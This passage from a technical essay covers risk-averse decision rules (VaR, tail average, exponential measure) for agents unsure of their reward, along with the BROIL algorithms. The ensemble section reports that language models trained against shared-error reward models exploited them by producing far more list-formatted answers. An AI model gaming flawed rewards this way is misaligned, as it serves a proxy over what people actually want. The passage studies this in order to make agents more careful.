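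The best solution is to include something whose value is the same under every hypothesis, as the original gray-ground task does. Javed and colleagues penalize distance from the goal at the same known rate under all five hypotheses, so b is in the same units throughout, and multiplying one hypothesis by ten would visibly change its distance penalty.

Sometimes no such common element exists. Philosophers face the same problem when they try to average over moral theories. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) points out that a theory stated in millionths of a unit would get far too much weight, and that theories as different as utilitarianism and deontology may have no common scale. It proposes averaging only the theories that are comparable and handling the remaining disagreement some other way. The argument also applies to reward hypotheses. If the owner wants quick deliveries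 under one hypothesis and has promised a neighbour never to drive on the grass under another, a program can still put both on one scale, but the tail average will then depend on an exchange rate that no evidence supports.

### What counts as zero

As the shaping example showed, a pessimistic rule needs the reward hypotheses to share a zero as well as a unit. Reward models trained on comparisons don't share a zero. They learn only how much better one answer is than another to the same question, so adding 10 to a model's scores for both answers changes none of its predictions.

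Eisenstein and colleagues note that such arbitrary offsets make the minimum and median across reward models meaningless. They add a small penalty during training that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. Xu and colleagues instead make the rewards of all recorded behaviours sum to zero. A behaviour's reward is then the logarithm of its odds of being preferred to the average recorded behaviour, so a reward of 2 means an 88% chance of being preferred. A behaviour with a reward of zero is as good as that average, which may itself be poor.

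With demonstrations, the designer can measure a policy by its value, v(π, r), or by its value relative to the demonstrator's, v(π, r) − v(π_E, r), where π_E is the demonstrator's policy. Brown and colleagues call the second measure baseline regret, although higher is better. Adding a constant to every policy's value under one hypothesis doesn't change baseline regret, because the constant cancels. Multiplying a hypothesis's rewards by ten multiplies its baseline regret by ten, so the designer still needs a common unit for the hypotheses.

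Brown and colleagues compared the two measures in a grid-world with an exit in the bottom right corner and red and white cells whose penalties the agent didn't know. One demonstration showed some preference for white over red and for reaching the exit. It gave no guidance for the top right, where the shortest way out led through red. The researchers drew 2,000 hypotheses from the posterior and set alpha to 0.95, with all the weight on the tail. The agent that used absolute value took a shortcut through a red cell, while the one that used regret avoided red completely.

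A smaller example with two hypotheses shows why. The agent can cross one red cell or go around it through three white ones, and the demonstrator also crossed three white cells.

| | White −3, red −4 | White −1, red −5 | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, absolute value | −4 | −5 | −5 |
| White route, absolute value | −9 | −3 | −9 |
| Shortcut, relative to demonstrator | +5 | −2 | −2 |
| White route, relative to demonstrator | 0 | 0 | 0 |

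In terms of absolute reward, the worst possibility is that all ground is penalized, which makes a long route bad. That possibility doesn't count against the white route when reward is measured relative to the demonstrator, because the demonstrator would have incurred the same penalties. The remaining danger is that red ground is much worse than white.

Regret therefore makes the demonstrator's behaviour the safe default, so how good that default is depends on the demonstrator. Suppose the person who demonstrated the gray-ground task had driven straight across, and leave aside what that would reveal about b. Relative to this person, crossing scores 0 under every hypothesis. Going round still loses nothing in absolute terms, but it now scores −50 with probability 0.4. A pessimistic robot would therefore cross at every tail share, although it went round before with the same five hypotheses.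 Regret suits a task with a skilled and careful demonstrator, while absolute value makes more sense when the demonstrations may be poor and the scale has a meaningful zero.

### How many samples a tail needs

A program usually works with a limited number of hypotheses drawn from the posterior, so a small tail contains few of them. With 2,000 samples, the 5% tail in the grid-world holds 100. In a separate study of machine repair, Brown and colleagues used an alpha of 0.99, which leaves 20. If the draws are independent, the number that fall in the true worst 1% has a standard deviation of about 4.4, so one batch might contain 16 and the next 24. Successive samples from a random walk resemble each other, which makes the estimate even less reliable. Even with independent draws, a hypothesis with a probability of one in a thousand is missing from about 14% of batches of 2,000.

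Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that worst-case planning over a whole route requires a single sampled reward function to capture the worst case for every type of ground at once. They got much more robust results by choosing the worst sample separately at each step, so that one sample could supply the penalty for lava and another the penalty for grass. This makes the robot more pessimistic, because it plans as if the true reward could change from step to step.

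Ensembles of reward models are far smaller, typically three to ten models according to Hahami and colleagues. With five equally weighted models, each holds 20% of the probability, so the tail average is the lowest score whether q is 20%, 5% or 1%. Tightening the level from 95% to 99% therefore doesn't change the result. An ensemble needs 20 models to have one in the 5% tail, and 400 to have 20 there.

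The developer can instead assume that the scores follow a bell curve and estimate the tail from their mean and variance. But the relative error of a variance estimated from K models is √(2/(K − 1)), which is about 71% for five models and 47% for ten. If the true variance is 1, five models will give an estimate between about 0.18 and 2.4 90% of the time. A variance penalty multiplies this estimate by k, so retraining the ensemble with new random seeds could change the penalty on an answer more than doubling k would. Reducing the relative error to 10% would take 201 models.

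### What the set leaves out

No tail share protects an agent from a hypothesis that is not in the set. Leaving out a bad hypothesis makes the agent bolder, as raising q does, even if nobody intends it. If the designer of the gray-ground robot had never thought of holes, the −500 column would be missing and the worst remaining value of b would be −40. A robot that loses 50 points by going round would then cross at every q, including under the worst-case rule.

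The form of the reward function can also rule out the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use rewards that are weighted sums of features, and they warn that their method would probably fail if the robot saw each type of ground only as a mixture of red, green and blue light. In their maps the target is yellow, grass is green and lava is red. On a screen, pure yellow is red plus green, so the target's score is the sum of the scores for lava and grass. If lava and grass both score below zero, the target scores lower than either. No weights describe what Alice wants, so drawing more samples would not help.

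A designer can add a hypothesis by hand to stand for whatever else might go wrong, but then has to invent its probability and the size of the loss. If the hypothesis has a probability of 1% and makes crossing worth −10,000, the tail average at q = 10% falls from −270 to about −1,260, and most of that figure comes from the two invented numbers.

Ensembles have the further problem that their members can all be wrong in the same way. Afrin and Shihab work out what this does to an average of J models whose errors have the same variance and an average correlation of ρ. The variance of the average's error, as a fraction of one model's, is 1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J. The expected disagreement among the models is (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J on the same scale. For five models:

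| Correlation of errors | Error variance of the average | Disagreement | Equivalent number of independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.1 |

As the correlation between the models' errors rises, their average becomes less accurate while the models appear to agree more. A variance penalty is therefore smallest where the ensemble is least reliable. Adding models helps little. With a correlation of 0.5, the average of even an unlimited number of models is no more accurate than the average of two independent ones.

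Ensembles built to save compute are particularly prone to correlated errors, because their members often share most of one network and differ only in the final layer. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) studies this design in a model that predicts a robot's movements and finds that the members' errors are correlated by construction. Five separately trained networks improved the ratio of error to spread by a factor of 2.0, but they also had 3.5 times as many parameters, so separate training may not explain the whole gain.

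Even fully separate reward models share some errors. In Eisenstein and colleagues' dialogue data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. When language models were trained against the reward models, the share of lists in their answers rose to roughly half for three of the five reward models, and for the ensemble of all five. The reward models gave lists similarly high scores, so comparing their scores did not reveal the error.

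Afrin and Shihab prove that an ensemble's scores alone cannot reveal an error that all its models share. If every model overrates long answers by one point, the scores are the same as if long answers really were one point better. To tell the two cases apart, a developer needs evidence from outside the ensemble, such as an exact check of whether an answer is correct. A single stronger judge is not enough, because noise in its verdicts looks just like a shared error. Afrin and Shihab's correction uses two outside measures, preferably of different kinds, such as an exact check and a separate judge, and their errors must be independent.

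## Choosing a measure of the bad tail

Once a designer has put the hypotheses on a common scale, every policy has one value for each hypothesis. A pessimistic rule has to turn those values into a single number. The main candidates are VaR, the tail average, the worst case and the exponential measure, which engineers call entropic risk. The exponential measure has its own setting for pessimism, θ.

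These measures can disagree enormously. Suppose an action is worth 0 under every hypothesis except one, which has a probability of one in a million and under which the action loses 5 million points.

| Measure | Value of the action |
|---|---|
| Plain average | −5 |
| VaR at 95% | 0 |
| Tail average, q = 5% | −100 |
| Exponential measure, θ = 0.01 | about −4,998,600 |
| Worst case | −5,000,000 |

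If avoiding the action loses 50 points, an agent using the plain average or VaR will take the action, while an agent using any of the other three measures will avoid it.

### What a quantile leaves out

If the worst hypothesis were worth −5,000,000 instead of −500, VaR at 95% for the gray ground would still be −40, but the plain average would fall from +5 to about −250,000, and the tail average at q = 10% from −270 to about −2.5 million. Now suppose going round loses 50 points. A robot that uses VaR would cross, because −40 is better than −50, while a robot that uses the plain average would go round. A designer who adopts VaR to make an agent cautious can therefore make it less cautious than if it used the plain average.

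*Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management* (Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori, 2001) points out that VaR at 5% is the smallest loss in the worst 5% of cases, although people often describe it as the largest. The paper calls it a "best of worst cases scenario". Its example is a portfolio that works like selling insurance, with frequent small gains and an occasional very large loss. If the insured event has a probability below 5%, VaR shows a profit. An agent faces the same pattern of gains and losses when it takes a shortcut that most owners welcome and a few would never forgive.

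Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, compare two options. The first costs 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. The second costs 1, 1.99 or ten billion, with the same probabilities. With a tail of 30%, the second option ranks better under VaR because its cost at the 70% quantile is 0.01 lower.

### Four axioms for a measure of risk

*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposes four properties that a measure of the risk of financial positions should have, and calls a measure coherent if it has all four. For an agent, a position is an action or a policy, and its possible payoffs are its values under the different hypotheses. In the table, V(X) is the score of action X, and higher scores are better.

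| Axiom | Formula | Meaning for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | V(X) ≥ V(Y) if X ≥ Y under every hypothesis | An action that is never worse than another scores at least as high |
| Translation invariance | V(X + c) = V(X) + c | Losing 2 more points under every hypothesis lowers the score by 2 |
| Positive homogeneity | V(βX) = βV(X) for β ≥ 0 | Counting all rewards in other units does not change the ranking |
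| Subadditivity | V(X + Y) ≥ V(X) + V(Y) | Two actions together score at least the sum of their separate scores |

Subadditivity gets its name from finance, where a higher number means more risk and the inequality points the other way.

Majumdar and Pavone justify the axioms for robots by imagining an agency that certifies a robot only if its owner deposits enough money to cover the damage it might do. The measure of risk is the size of the deposit. Monotonicity then means that a robot that always does at least as much damage as another needs at least as large a deposit. This argument assumes that all damage can be measured in money. An agent with an uncertain objective has no common unit until somebody puts its hypotheses about that objective on one scale, and the axioms don't determine how to do that. Positive homogeneity, for example, determines how the risk changes when the losses under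 every hypothesis are multiplied by ten, but not when only one hypothesis is rescaled.

The variance penalty violates monotonicity, the least controversial axiom. In an example from Majumdar and Pavone, one robot controller has a cost of 1, 2, 3 or 4 under four equally likely disturbances, and another has a cost of 2, 2, 3 or 4. The first controller's cost is never higher and is sometimes lower, but it varies more. If the score is the average cost plus the variance, the first controller scores 3.75 and the second 3.44, so the robot picks the second. A variance penalty can therefore make an agent reject an improvement that has no downside, because the improvement is uncertain.

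VaR satisfies every axiom except subadditivity. The plain average, the worst case and the tail average satisfy all four. So does any weighted mixture of tail averages with different values of q, such as Buchak's rule with r(p) = p². The blend produced by the mixing weight lambda is also such a mixture, because the plain average is the tail average at q = 100%. Mixtures of tail averages are the only measures left if a designer adds two more axioms. The first is that only the probabilities of the different values matter, and the second is that an agent gets no credit for spreading its risks across ones that always rise and fall together. The axioms narrow the choice of measure, but they allow everything from no pessimism to the worst case.

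Majumdar and Pavone themselves doubt that subadditivity suits low-level control. A humanoid robot may have to keep its torso upright and its gaze on a target, and since it can't do one without the other, it is unclear what the risk of each task alone would mean. In insurance, *Can a coherent risk measure be too subadditive?* (2008) shows that a subadditive rule can let two merging companies hold so much less capital that the risk of a shortfall rises. The insurance objection applies to an agent only if it keeps a reserve against its mistakes, such as a repair budget, and the designer uses the measure to set the reserve's size.

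### Two actions that pass separately and fail together

Suppose a household robot is considering two shortcuts, crossing a flower border and stacking plates in a new way. Each shortcut has a 0.96 probability of gaining 1 point and a 0.04 probability of losing 100 because the owner minds. The two risks are independent, so learning how the owner feels about the flowers would reveal nothing about the plates.

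Either shortcut alone gains 1 point with a probability above 95%, so its VaR at 95% is +1. If the robot takes both, there are three possible results:

- The owner minds neither, with probability 0.96² = 0.9216, and the robot gains 2 points.
- The owner minds one, with probability 2 × 0.96 × 0.04 = 0.0768, and the robot loses 99.
- The owner minds both, with probability 0.04² = 0.0016, and the robot loses 200.

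The chance of gaining 2 is now below 95%, so VaR falls to −99.

At q = 5%, the tail average for a single shortcut covers the 4% chance of losing 100 and another 1% in which the robot gains 1, which gives (−4 + 0.01)/0.05 = −79.8. For both shortcuts, it covers the 0.16% chance of losing 200 and another 4.84% in which the robot loses 99, which gives (−0.32 − 4.79)/0.05, or about −102.

| | One shortcut | Sum of the separate scores | Both together |
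|---|---|---|---|
| VaR at 95% | +1 | +2 | −99 |
| Tail average, q = 5% | −79.8 | −159.6 | −102.2 |

VaR violates subadditivity because the two shortcuts together score −99, far below the +2 sum of their separate scores. The tail average satisfies it because the combined score of −102.2 is better than the separate sum of −159.6. Each shortcut also passes under VaR, even though it loses about 3 points on average. A robot that uses VaR to check its plan one step at a time could therefore approve every step of a plan that it would reject as a whole.

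The result depends on the two doubts being separate. If a single question about the owner decides how both shortcuts turn out, the robot gains 2 with probability 0.96 and loses 200 with probability 0.04. VaR is then +2 and the tail average is −159.6, each equal to the sum of the two shortcuts' individual scores. VaR is consistent here, but it still doesn't reflect the possible loss of 200.

Minimizing VaR can also discourage an agent from spreading its risks. Acerbi and colleagues consider two bonds that never default together. Each pays 90 with probability 2%, 70 with probability 3% and 100 otherwise, for an average of 98.9. Measured as a loss from the average, VaR at 5% is 17.8 for two of the same bond and 27.8 for one of each, so an investor who minimizes VaR would put everything into one bond. The tail average is 41.8 for two of the same bond and 27.8 for one of each, so an investor who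 minimizes it would hold both.

Acerbi and colleagues also prove that the tail average always satisfies subadditivity. An action's tail average covers the share q of probability that is worst for that action. The tail average of two actions together covers a single share q for both, and that share can't be worse for either action than the action's own worst share. The combined score therefore can't fall below the sum of the separate scores.

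### Two ways to calculate the tail average

Written out, the formula for the tail average that Brown and colleagues use, which comes from Rockafellar and Uryasev, is

tail average of X = max over σ of [ σ − (1/q) × E(max(σ − X, 0)) ],

where E is the average over the hypotheses. Javed and colleagues note that for a finite list of hypotheses, the expression in brackets is made up of straight lines, so a program only needs to try the value of each hypothesis as σ. For the gray ground with q = 30%, this gives:

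| σ | Average shortfall below σ | σ − shortfall/0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| −500 | 0 | −500 |
| −40 | 23 | −116.7 |
| 0 | 27 | −90 |
| 40 | 39 | −90 |
| 50 | 45 | −100 |

The largest result, −90, is the tail average. Raising σ by one point adds one point to the first term and increases the amount subtracted in the second term by 1/q times the total probability of the hypotheses below σ. Raising σ therefore increases the result until those hypotheses have a combined probability of q. For the gray ground, that probability is exactly 30% for every σ between 0 and 40, so both values of σ give the same result.

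The tail average is also the plain average under probabilities chosen by an adversary who wants the action to look as bad as possible. The adversary may multiply the probability of any hypothesis by up to 1/q, but the new probabilities must still sum to one. The value of q therefore sets how much the adversary can raise any probability.

With q = 10%, the adversary can multiply each hypothesis's probability by up to ten. It raises the two worst hypotheses for the gray ground from 5% each to 50% each, and the average becomes 0.5 × (−500) + 0.5 × (−40) = −270. With q = 30%, the limit is 3.33. The two worst hypotheses rise to 16.7% each, the hypothesis worth 0 takes the remaining 66.7%, and the average is −90.

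An agent that maximizes its tail average is therefore one that maximizes an ordinary average but doesn't fully trust its own probabilities. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's similar rule, an agent judges each action by whichever probability distribution in a set is worst for that action. Every coherent measure works this way, and the measures differ only in which distributions the set contains.

At q = 100% the adversary can't change anything, so the result is the plain average. When q is no larger than the probability of the worst hypothesis, the adversary can put all the probability on that hypothesis, and the result is the worst case. For the gray ground, this happens when q is 5% or below. Majumdar and Pavone object that a self-driving car that plans for the worst case would never leave the garage, because a crash is always possible. Capping the adversary avoids this problem. If the probability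 of a crash is one in a million, q = 5% raises it only to one in 50,000.

The adversary's limit can cover bad luck as well as mistaken hypotheses. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that knows its reward function but doesn't know which model of its environment is true. They apply the tail average to the total reward of each run and prove that the adversary must then split its limit between changing the probabilities of the models and changing the luck within each model. With q = 5%, the limit is 20. The adversary could make a bad model four times as probable and a run of bad luck within that model five times as probable, but it could not multiply both by 20. A designer worried only about the objective can instead apply the tail average to v(π, r), which already averages over luck, so that the adversary can use the whole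 factor of 20 on the reward hypotheses.

### The exponential measure

The exponential measure gives more weight to a value the lower it is, without a sharp edge where the tail begins:

V(X) = −(1/θ) × ln E(exp(−θX)).

When θ is close to zero, the result is close to the plain average minus θ/2 times the variance. As θ grows, it approaches the worst case. For the gray ground, the results are:

| θ | Value of crossing | Decision, if going round is worth 0 |
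|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | +4.3 | cross |
| 0.001 | −3.2 | go round |
| 0.01 | −210 | go round |
| 0.1 | −470 | go round |

At θ = 0.01, the hypothesis worth −500 has a probability of only 5% but supplies 91% of the average inside the logarithm. When a loss is much larger than 1/θ, its probability has little effect on the score. For the one-in-a-million hypothesis at the start of this section, the low probability improved the score by only ln(1,000,000)/0.01, or about 1,400 points, on a loss of 5 million. A designer who chooses the exponential measure as a mild compromise may therefore get something close to the worst-case rule whenever one hypothesis involves a very large loss.

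The exponential measure satisfies monotonicity and translation invariance, but violates positive homogeneity and subadditivity. With θ = 0.001, crossing the gray ground once scores −3.2. Crossing twice, with the same hypothesis true both times, scores −28.5, far below −6.4, which is twice the score for one crossing. This is a drawback in practice because θ depends on the unit of reward. If the designer starts counting reward in hundredths of a point and leaves θ unchanged, the agent becomes far more cautious.

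The same violation can also be an advantage. Herdegen, Khan and Munari (2024), in *Risk, utility and sensitivity to large losses*, ask whether a measure rejects every action that can lose once the action is large enough. VaR and the tail average both fail this test. Suppose an action loses 100 with probability 1% and otherwise gains 50. With q = 5%, the worst tail contains the 1% loss and 4% of gains, so the tail average is (−1 + 2)/0.05 = +20. Because of positive homogeneity, the gains in the tail offset the loss at every scale, so an action a million times as large scores +20 million despite a 1% chance of losing 100 million.

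The exponential measure with θ = 0.01 gives the original action a score of about +47, but the same action at ten times the size scores about −540. This is sensible if a large loss is more than proportionally bad, for example because the owner can replace one broken plate but not the whole kitchen.

A defender of plain averaging can accept the exponential measure, since it ranks actions exactly as expected utility does when the utility of a reward x is −exp(−θx). The caution then comes from the values assigned to outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. Other utility functions also pass Herdegen and colleagues' test. The tail average instead reweights each hypothesis according to its rank, and within the tail, every extra point of loss counts the same.

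The exponential measure also appears in language-model training. It is smooth, which can make training easier, whereas the tail average has a corner wherever a hypothesis enters or leaves the tail. Javed and colleagues found that their robot training could become unstable when almost all the weight was on the tail, and they thought this abrupt boundary was probably the cause. The exponential measure gave them results similar to those with the tail average.

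### The case for quantiles

VaR ignores the size of extreme losses, but it still has serious defenders. One defence is that subadditivity rarely fails in practice. In *Subadditivity Re–Examined*, Daníelsson, Jorgensen and colleagues (2005) study returns with fat tails, where the probability of a loss larger than x falls roughly in proportion to 1/x^a. The number a is the tail index, and a lower index means a fatter tail. They prove that if the index is above 1, VaR is subadditive for two returns far enough into the tail, even when the returns depend on each other. Most financial assets meet this condition, with an index between 3 and 5.

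In their formula for two independent assets, an index of 4 gives each asset a 1% VaR loss of about 3.2 and the pair a loss of about 3.8, well below the sum of 6.3. With an index of 0.5, each asset has a VaR loss of 10,000 and the pair has a loss of 40,000, twice the sum.

The exceptions include assets that usually hardly move but occasionally jump, such as a currency with a fixed exchange rate that the government might devalue. Daníelsson and colleagues simulated pairs of assets that each had a 0.5% chance of a large fall. When the falls were independent, VaR at 1% violated subadditivity 44% of the time in samples of a million observations. VaR at 5% never did, because the falls were too rare to affect the 5th percentile of returns.

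Reward hypotheses can easily resemble the currency more than the ordinary assets. Each of the two shortcuts brings either a small gain or a rare large loss, with nothing in between. The gray ground has some values in between, but its worst hypothesis, at −500, is far below the next worst, at −40. The theorem also applies only deep in the tail, so it gives no guarantee when a designer sets q at 30%. Even where VaR is subadditive, it doesn't reflect how large the most extreme losses are.

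VaR's insensitivity to the far tail can also be defended as an advantage. *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (Kou and Peng, 2014) argues that data provide little information about the far tail, so a good measure should not change much when the model of that tail changes slightly. If the designer revises the worst value of b from −500 to −600, the tail average at q = 10% falls from −270 to −320, while VaR at 95% stays at −40. If −500 is little more than a guess, the tail average is partly a guess too. It is also harder to test against data than VaR.

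Kou and Peng point out that VaR can be read as the median of a wider tail. The VaR at 97.5% is the median loss in the worst 5% of cases, so a designer can describe it as a typical bad case. They recommend this "median shortfall" in place of the tail average. For the gray ground, the median of the worst 10% is −40 and the average is −270. The median is a poor summary here because half of that tail is worth −500.

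They also argue that the tail average can miss large losses. Suppose that within the tail, one policy has a 10% chance of losing 1,000, another has a 0.01% chance of losing a million, and both otherwise lose nothing. Both have a tail average of −100. They are right that the tail average doesn't reveal the largest possible loss, but this is a milder fault than VaR's. The two averages match only because the larger loss is rarer. If a loss grows and its probability stays the same, the tail average falls, but VaR may not.

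The robustness argument also assumes that the policy stays the same when the measure changes. In *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures*, Embrechts, Schied and Wang (2018) take the position that scores best on each measure under an estimated model, then check how much its score changes if the true model is slightly different. For many simple problems, the score changes sharply under VaR and only gradually under the tail average. Earlier studies, which applied both measures to the same position, reached the opposite conclusion about which measure is more robust.

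For example, an agent might choose between two actions that each normally gain 1 point. One has a 10% chance of losing 10 points, and the other has a 4.9% chance of losing 10,000. VaR at 95% scores them at −10 and +1, so the agent takes the action that can lose 10,000. If the true chance of that loss is 5.1%, the action's VaR is −10,000. The tail average at q = 5% scores it at about −9,800 with the original probability and −10,000 with the corrected one. This objection to VaR is particularly serious for AI agents because they search for high-scoring policies. Under VaR, that search favors policies whose disasters are just rare enough to fall outside the limit, and a small error in the probabilities is enough to put them back inside.

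### VaR as a worst case over most hypotheses

Recent work on prediction sets makes a more favourable case for VaR. A prediction set is a list of possibilities that contains the truth with at least some chosen probability, such as 95%. For example, a doctor's program might list three possible diagnoses instead of naming only the most likely one. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent can achieve the highest possible VaR by choosing a suitable prediction set and planning for the worst case within it. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) gives a short proof for a single decision with known probabilities.

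An action's VaR is the highest worst-case value it can have on any set of hypotheses with a combined probability of at least 95%. No such set can give a worst case above the VaR, because if the action is worth at least m under every hypothesis in the set, it is worth at least m with a probability of at least 95%, so its VaR is at least m. The set of all hypotheses under which the action is worth at least its VaR reaches this limit. By the definition of VaR, these hypotheses have a combined probability of at least 95%, and the action's worst value among them is no lower than the VaR.

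For the gray ground, the best such set leaves out the hypothesis worth −500, so the worst remaining value is −40. VaR is thus a worst-case rule that first discards up to 5% of the probability. Its flaw is that it discards whichever hypotheses make the action look worst. Cohen and Hutter's agent also plans for the worst case over a limited set of models, but it keeps the most probable ones, regardless of which action they favour.

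A designer can make the same separation by fixing the prediction set before looking at the actions. Simeone shows that planning for the worst case within any set that covers 95% still guarantees at least that worst-case value with 95% probability, although a different set might guarantee a higher value. This guarantee is useful when all failures are about equally bad. If a delivery robot either arrives on time or misses the delivery, the designer may only need to know that it has a 95% chance of arriving on time. The guarantee is less useful for the lawn, where the remaining 5% could mean a few bent blades of grass or a broken water main.

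Conformal prediction can build such sets from past cases, even when the true probabilities are unknown. Kiyani and colleagues use it to get a guarantee that holds on average over many cases, though not necessarily in each one. The method requires past cases in which somebody later learned the right answer, as when a test confirms a diagnosis. For an uncertain objective, the right answer would be the owner's true reward function, which almost nobody can write down. A designer could collect owners' verdicts on particular actions instead, but the guarantee would then cover only actions and owners like those in the data.

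## Computing a cautious policy and its cost

Once the designer has chosen the hypotheses, the measure and the level, a program has to find the policy with the best score. The gray ground has only two routes, but on a grid of 60 by 60 squares with four moves from each, the number of fixed policies has more than 2,000 digits.

In 2020 Brown and colleagues found an exact method for environments with a list of states and known transition probabilities. They called it BROIL, for Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning. A year later Javed and colleagues adapted it to agents that learn by trial and error, and called their version PG-BROIL, where PG stands for policy gradient. Both methods look for the policy π that maximizes

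λ × average of v(π, r) + (1 − λ) × tail average of v(π, r),

where the average and the tail average run over the reward hypotheses. Brown and colleagues include the plain average because an agent that looks only at the tail can become absurdly cautious, like a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway.

### Solving for the policy exactly

BROIL searches through visit counts instead of policies. The count u(s, a) is the expected number of times that the agent is in state s and takes action a, with later visits counting somewhat less. The value of a policy under hypothesis i is then a simple sum, vᵢ = Σ u(s, a) rᵢ(s, a). This makes the search a linear program, a type of problem in which the objective and all the conditions are sums of unknowns multiplied by known numbers. The program maximizes

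λ Σ pᵢvᵢ + (1 − λ) × (σ − (1/q) Σ pᵢzᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability of hypothesis i. It chooses the counts u, the tail edge σ and the shortfalls zᵢ, subject to these conditions:

- The visits balance. The total count for a state equals the probability of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from all states: Σₐ u(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) u(s′, a′), where the second sum runs over every s′ and a′.
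- No count is negative.
- Each zᵢ is at least 0 and at least σ − vᵢ, so it measures how far hypothesis i falls short of σ.

The last bracket in the objective is the formula for the tail average used earlier. That formula is a maximum over σ, so σ and the policy can be optimized together. Standard software finds the exact optimum in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The probability of taking action a in state s is then the count u(s, a) divided by the total count for s.

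Brown and colleagues solved a 60-by-60 grid in about two minutes on a laptop. They report that an earlier method took two hours on a grid of similar size. That method took the tail average over chance outcomes under a known reward, which is a harder problem because the best next move can depend on how the run has gone so far.

### The machine-repair study

Brown and colleagues tested BROIL on a factory with many identical machines that each age through four stages. At every stage, the factory can replace parts or do nothing. New parts are expensive, but doing nothing may lead to damage, and the cost of that damage is uncertain. Under their prior, doing nothing is cheap on average, but the chance of a very large cost grows as the machine ages.

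The experiment used 2,000 reward functions drawn from this prior, with alpha set to 0.99. The linear program then has 2,009 unknowns: eight visit counts, one tail edge and 2,000 shortfalls. With λ = 1, the factory never repairs anything, because doing nothing is cheaper on average. As λ falls, it repairs some of the time. With λ = 0, it sometimes repairs machines in the second and third stages and always repairs those in the oldest stage.

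Each value of λ gives a policy, and plotting these policies' average returns against their tail averages gives a trade-off curve. In this study, giving up a little average return greatly improved the tail average. BROIL accepts a one-point loss in average return only if the tail average rises by at least λ/(1 − λ) points, which is 4 points at λ = 0.8 and 0.25 at λ = 0.2.

The curve's favourable shape depends heavily on the prior, under which rare, very expensive failures are possible and repairs are a fairly cheap protection against them. If a designer draws the curve with the same samples that the program used to choose the policies, the optimizer's curse will make the tail look better than it is.

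The repairs at λ between 0 and 1 are partly random, and randomizing can itself be a hedge. Suppose there are two hypotheses about a machine:

| | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never repair | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Always repair | −2 | −8 | −8 |
| Repair 5 times out of 8 | −5 | −5 | −5 |

The policy in the last row protects a factory with thousands of machines, which will lose about 5 per machine under either hypothesis. An owner who decides once for a single machine lacks that protection, because the decision depends on one toss of a weighted coin. That owner still loses 10 if the coin comes up "don't repair" and the first hypothesis is true. BROIL scores the two cases identically because v(π, r) averages over the coin toss.

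Randomizing is also sometimes impractical. *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity* (Ruan, Chen and Ho, 2023) notes that it is unworkable in some areas of medicine and makes a policy harder to evaluate after deployment. But requiring one action per state can make the policy much harder to compute. *Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models* (Steimle, 2021) reports that exact methods for a related problem, planning across several candidate models of the environment, use yes-or-no variables for the policy and have handled only small cases.

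### Why VaR is harder to maximize

VaR at 95% is a policy's worst case after discarding the 5% of hypotheses under which it performs worst. If the discarded hypotheses are fixed, finding the best policy is another linear program. The full problem is harder because the discarded hypotheses depend on the policy, so both must be chosen together. With three equally likely hypotheses, VaR at a confidence level of two thirds excludes each policy's worst hypothesis, while the tail average with q = 1/3 uses only that hypothesis.

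| Policy | Value under each hypothesis | VaR | Tail average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −9, 3, 3 | 3 | −9 |
| Half A, half B | −3, 3, −3 | −3 | −3 |
| B | 3, 3, −9 | 3 | −9 |

The tail average has a single peak, at the even mixture, so a program that keeps making small improvements will reach it. VaR has a peak at each end and a valley between them. If one peak were higher than the other, a program that started near the lower one could get stuck there.

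A program can try discarding each of three hypotheses in turn, but with 2,000 equally likely hypotheses and a level of 95%, there are about 10^171 ways to discard 100 of them. Delage and Mannor (2010) showed in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty* that maximizing VaR is NP-hard. The number of combinations isn't enough to prove this, since a problem can have many combinations and still be easy, as the linear program for the 60-by-60 grid shows. NP-hardness means that a polynomial-time method that worked in every case would also quickly solve every problem whose answers are easy to check, and nobody has found such a method. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) instead uses worst-case planning to compute policies whose returns are good with high confidence.

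The problem becomes easy when the rewards jointly follow a bell curve. VaR at 95% is then the average minus 1.645 standard deviations, and the tail average is the average minus 2.063 standard deviations. Both have a single peak. On the gray ground, however, the true VaR is −40 and the true tail average is −500, while a bell curve with the correct mean and variance would give about −190 and −239.

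Ruan and colleagues build on the easy case by blending the average with VaR and adding protection against errors in the estimated distribution of rewards. In tests with 100 to 500 sampled rewards, on random problems and on machine replacement, their method did better than BROIL on both average return and VaR. The average return is stronger evidence for their method than the VaR result, because BROIL maximizes the tail average and they did not score the policies on it.

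### Learning a policy by trial and error

Many robots have no list of states and no known transition probabilities. A policy gradient method represents the policy as a neural network and adjusts it in small steps, making actions that turned out well more likely. PG-BROIL repeats the following steps:

1. Run the current policy many times and record what happens.
2. Score every recorded run under every hypothesis. The average score under hypothesis i is an estimate of vᵢ.
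3. Find the tail edge σ by trying each vᵢ in the formula for the tail average and keeping the one that gives the largest result.
4. Give each hypothesis at or below the edge a weight of λ + (1 − λ)/q, and every other hypothesis a weight of λ.
5. For each action in each run, estimate under every hypothesis how much better it was than the policy's usual behaviour. Multiply each estimate by the hypothesis's probability and weight, and add up the results.
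6. Adjust the network so that actions with a positive total become more likely and actions with a negative total less likely.

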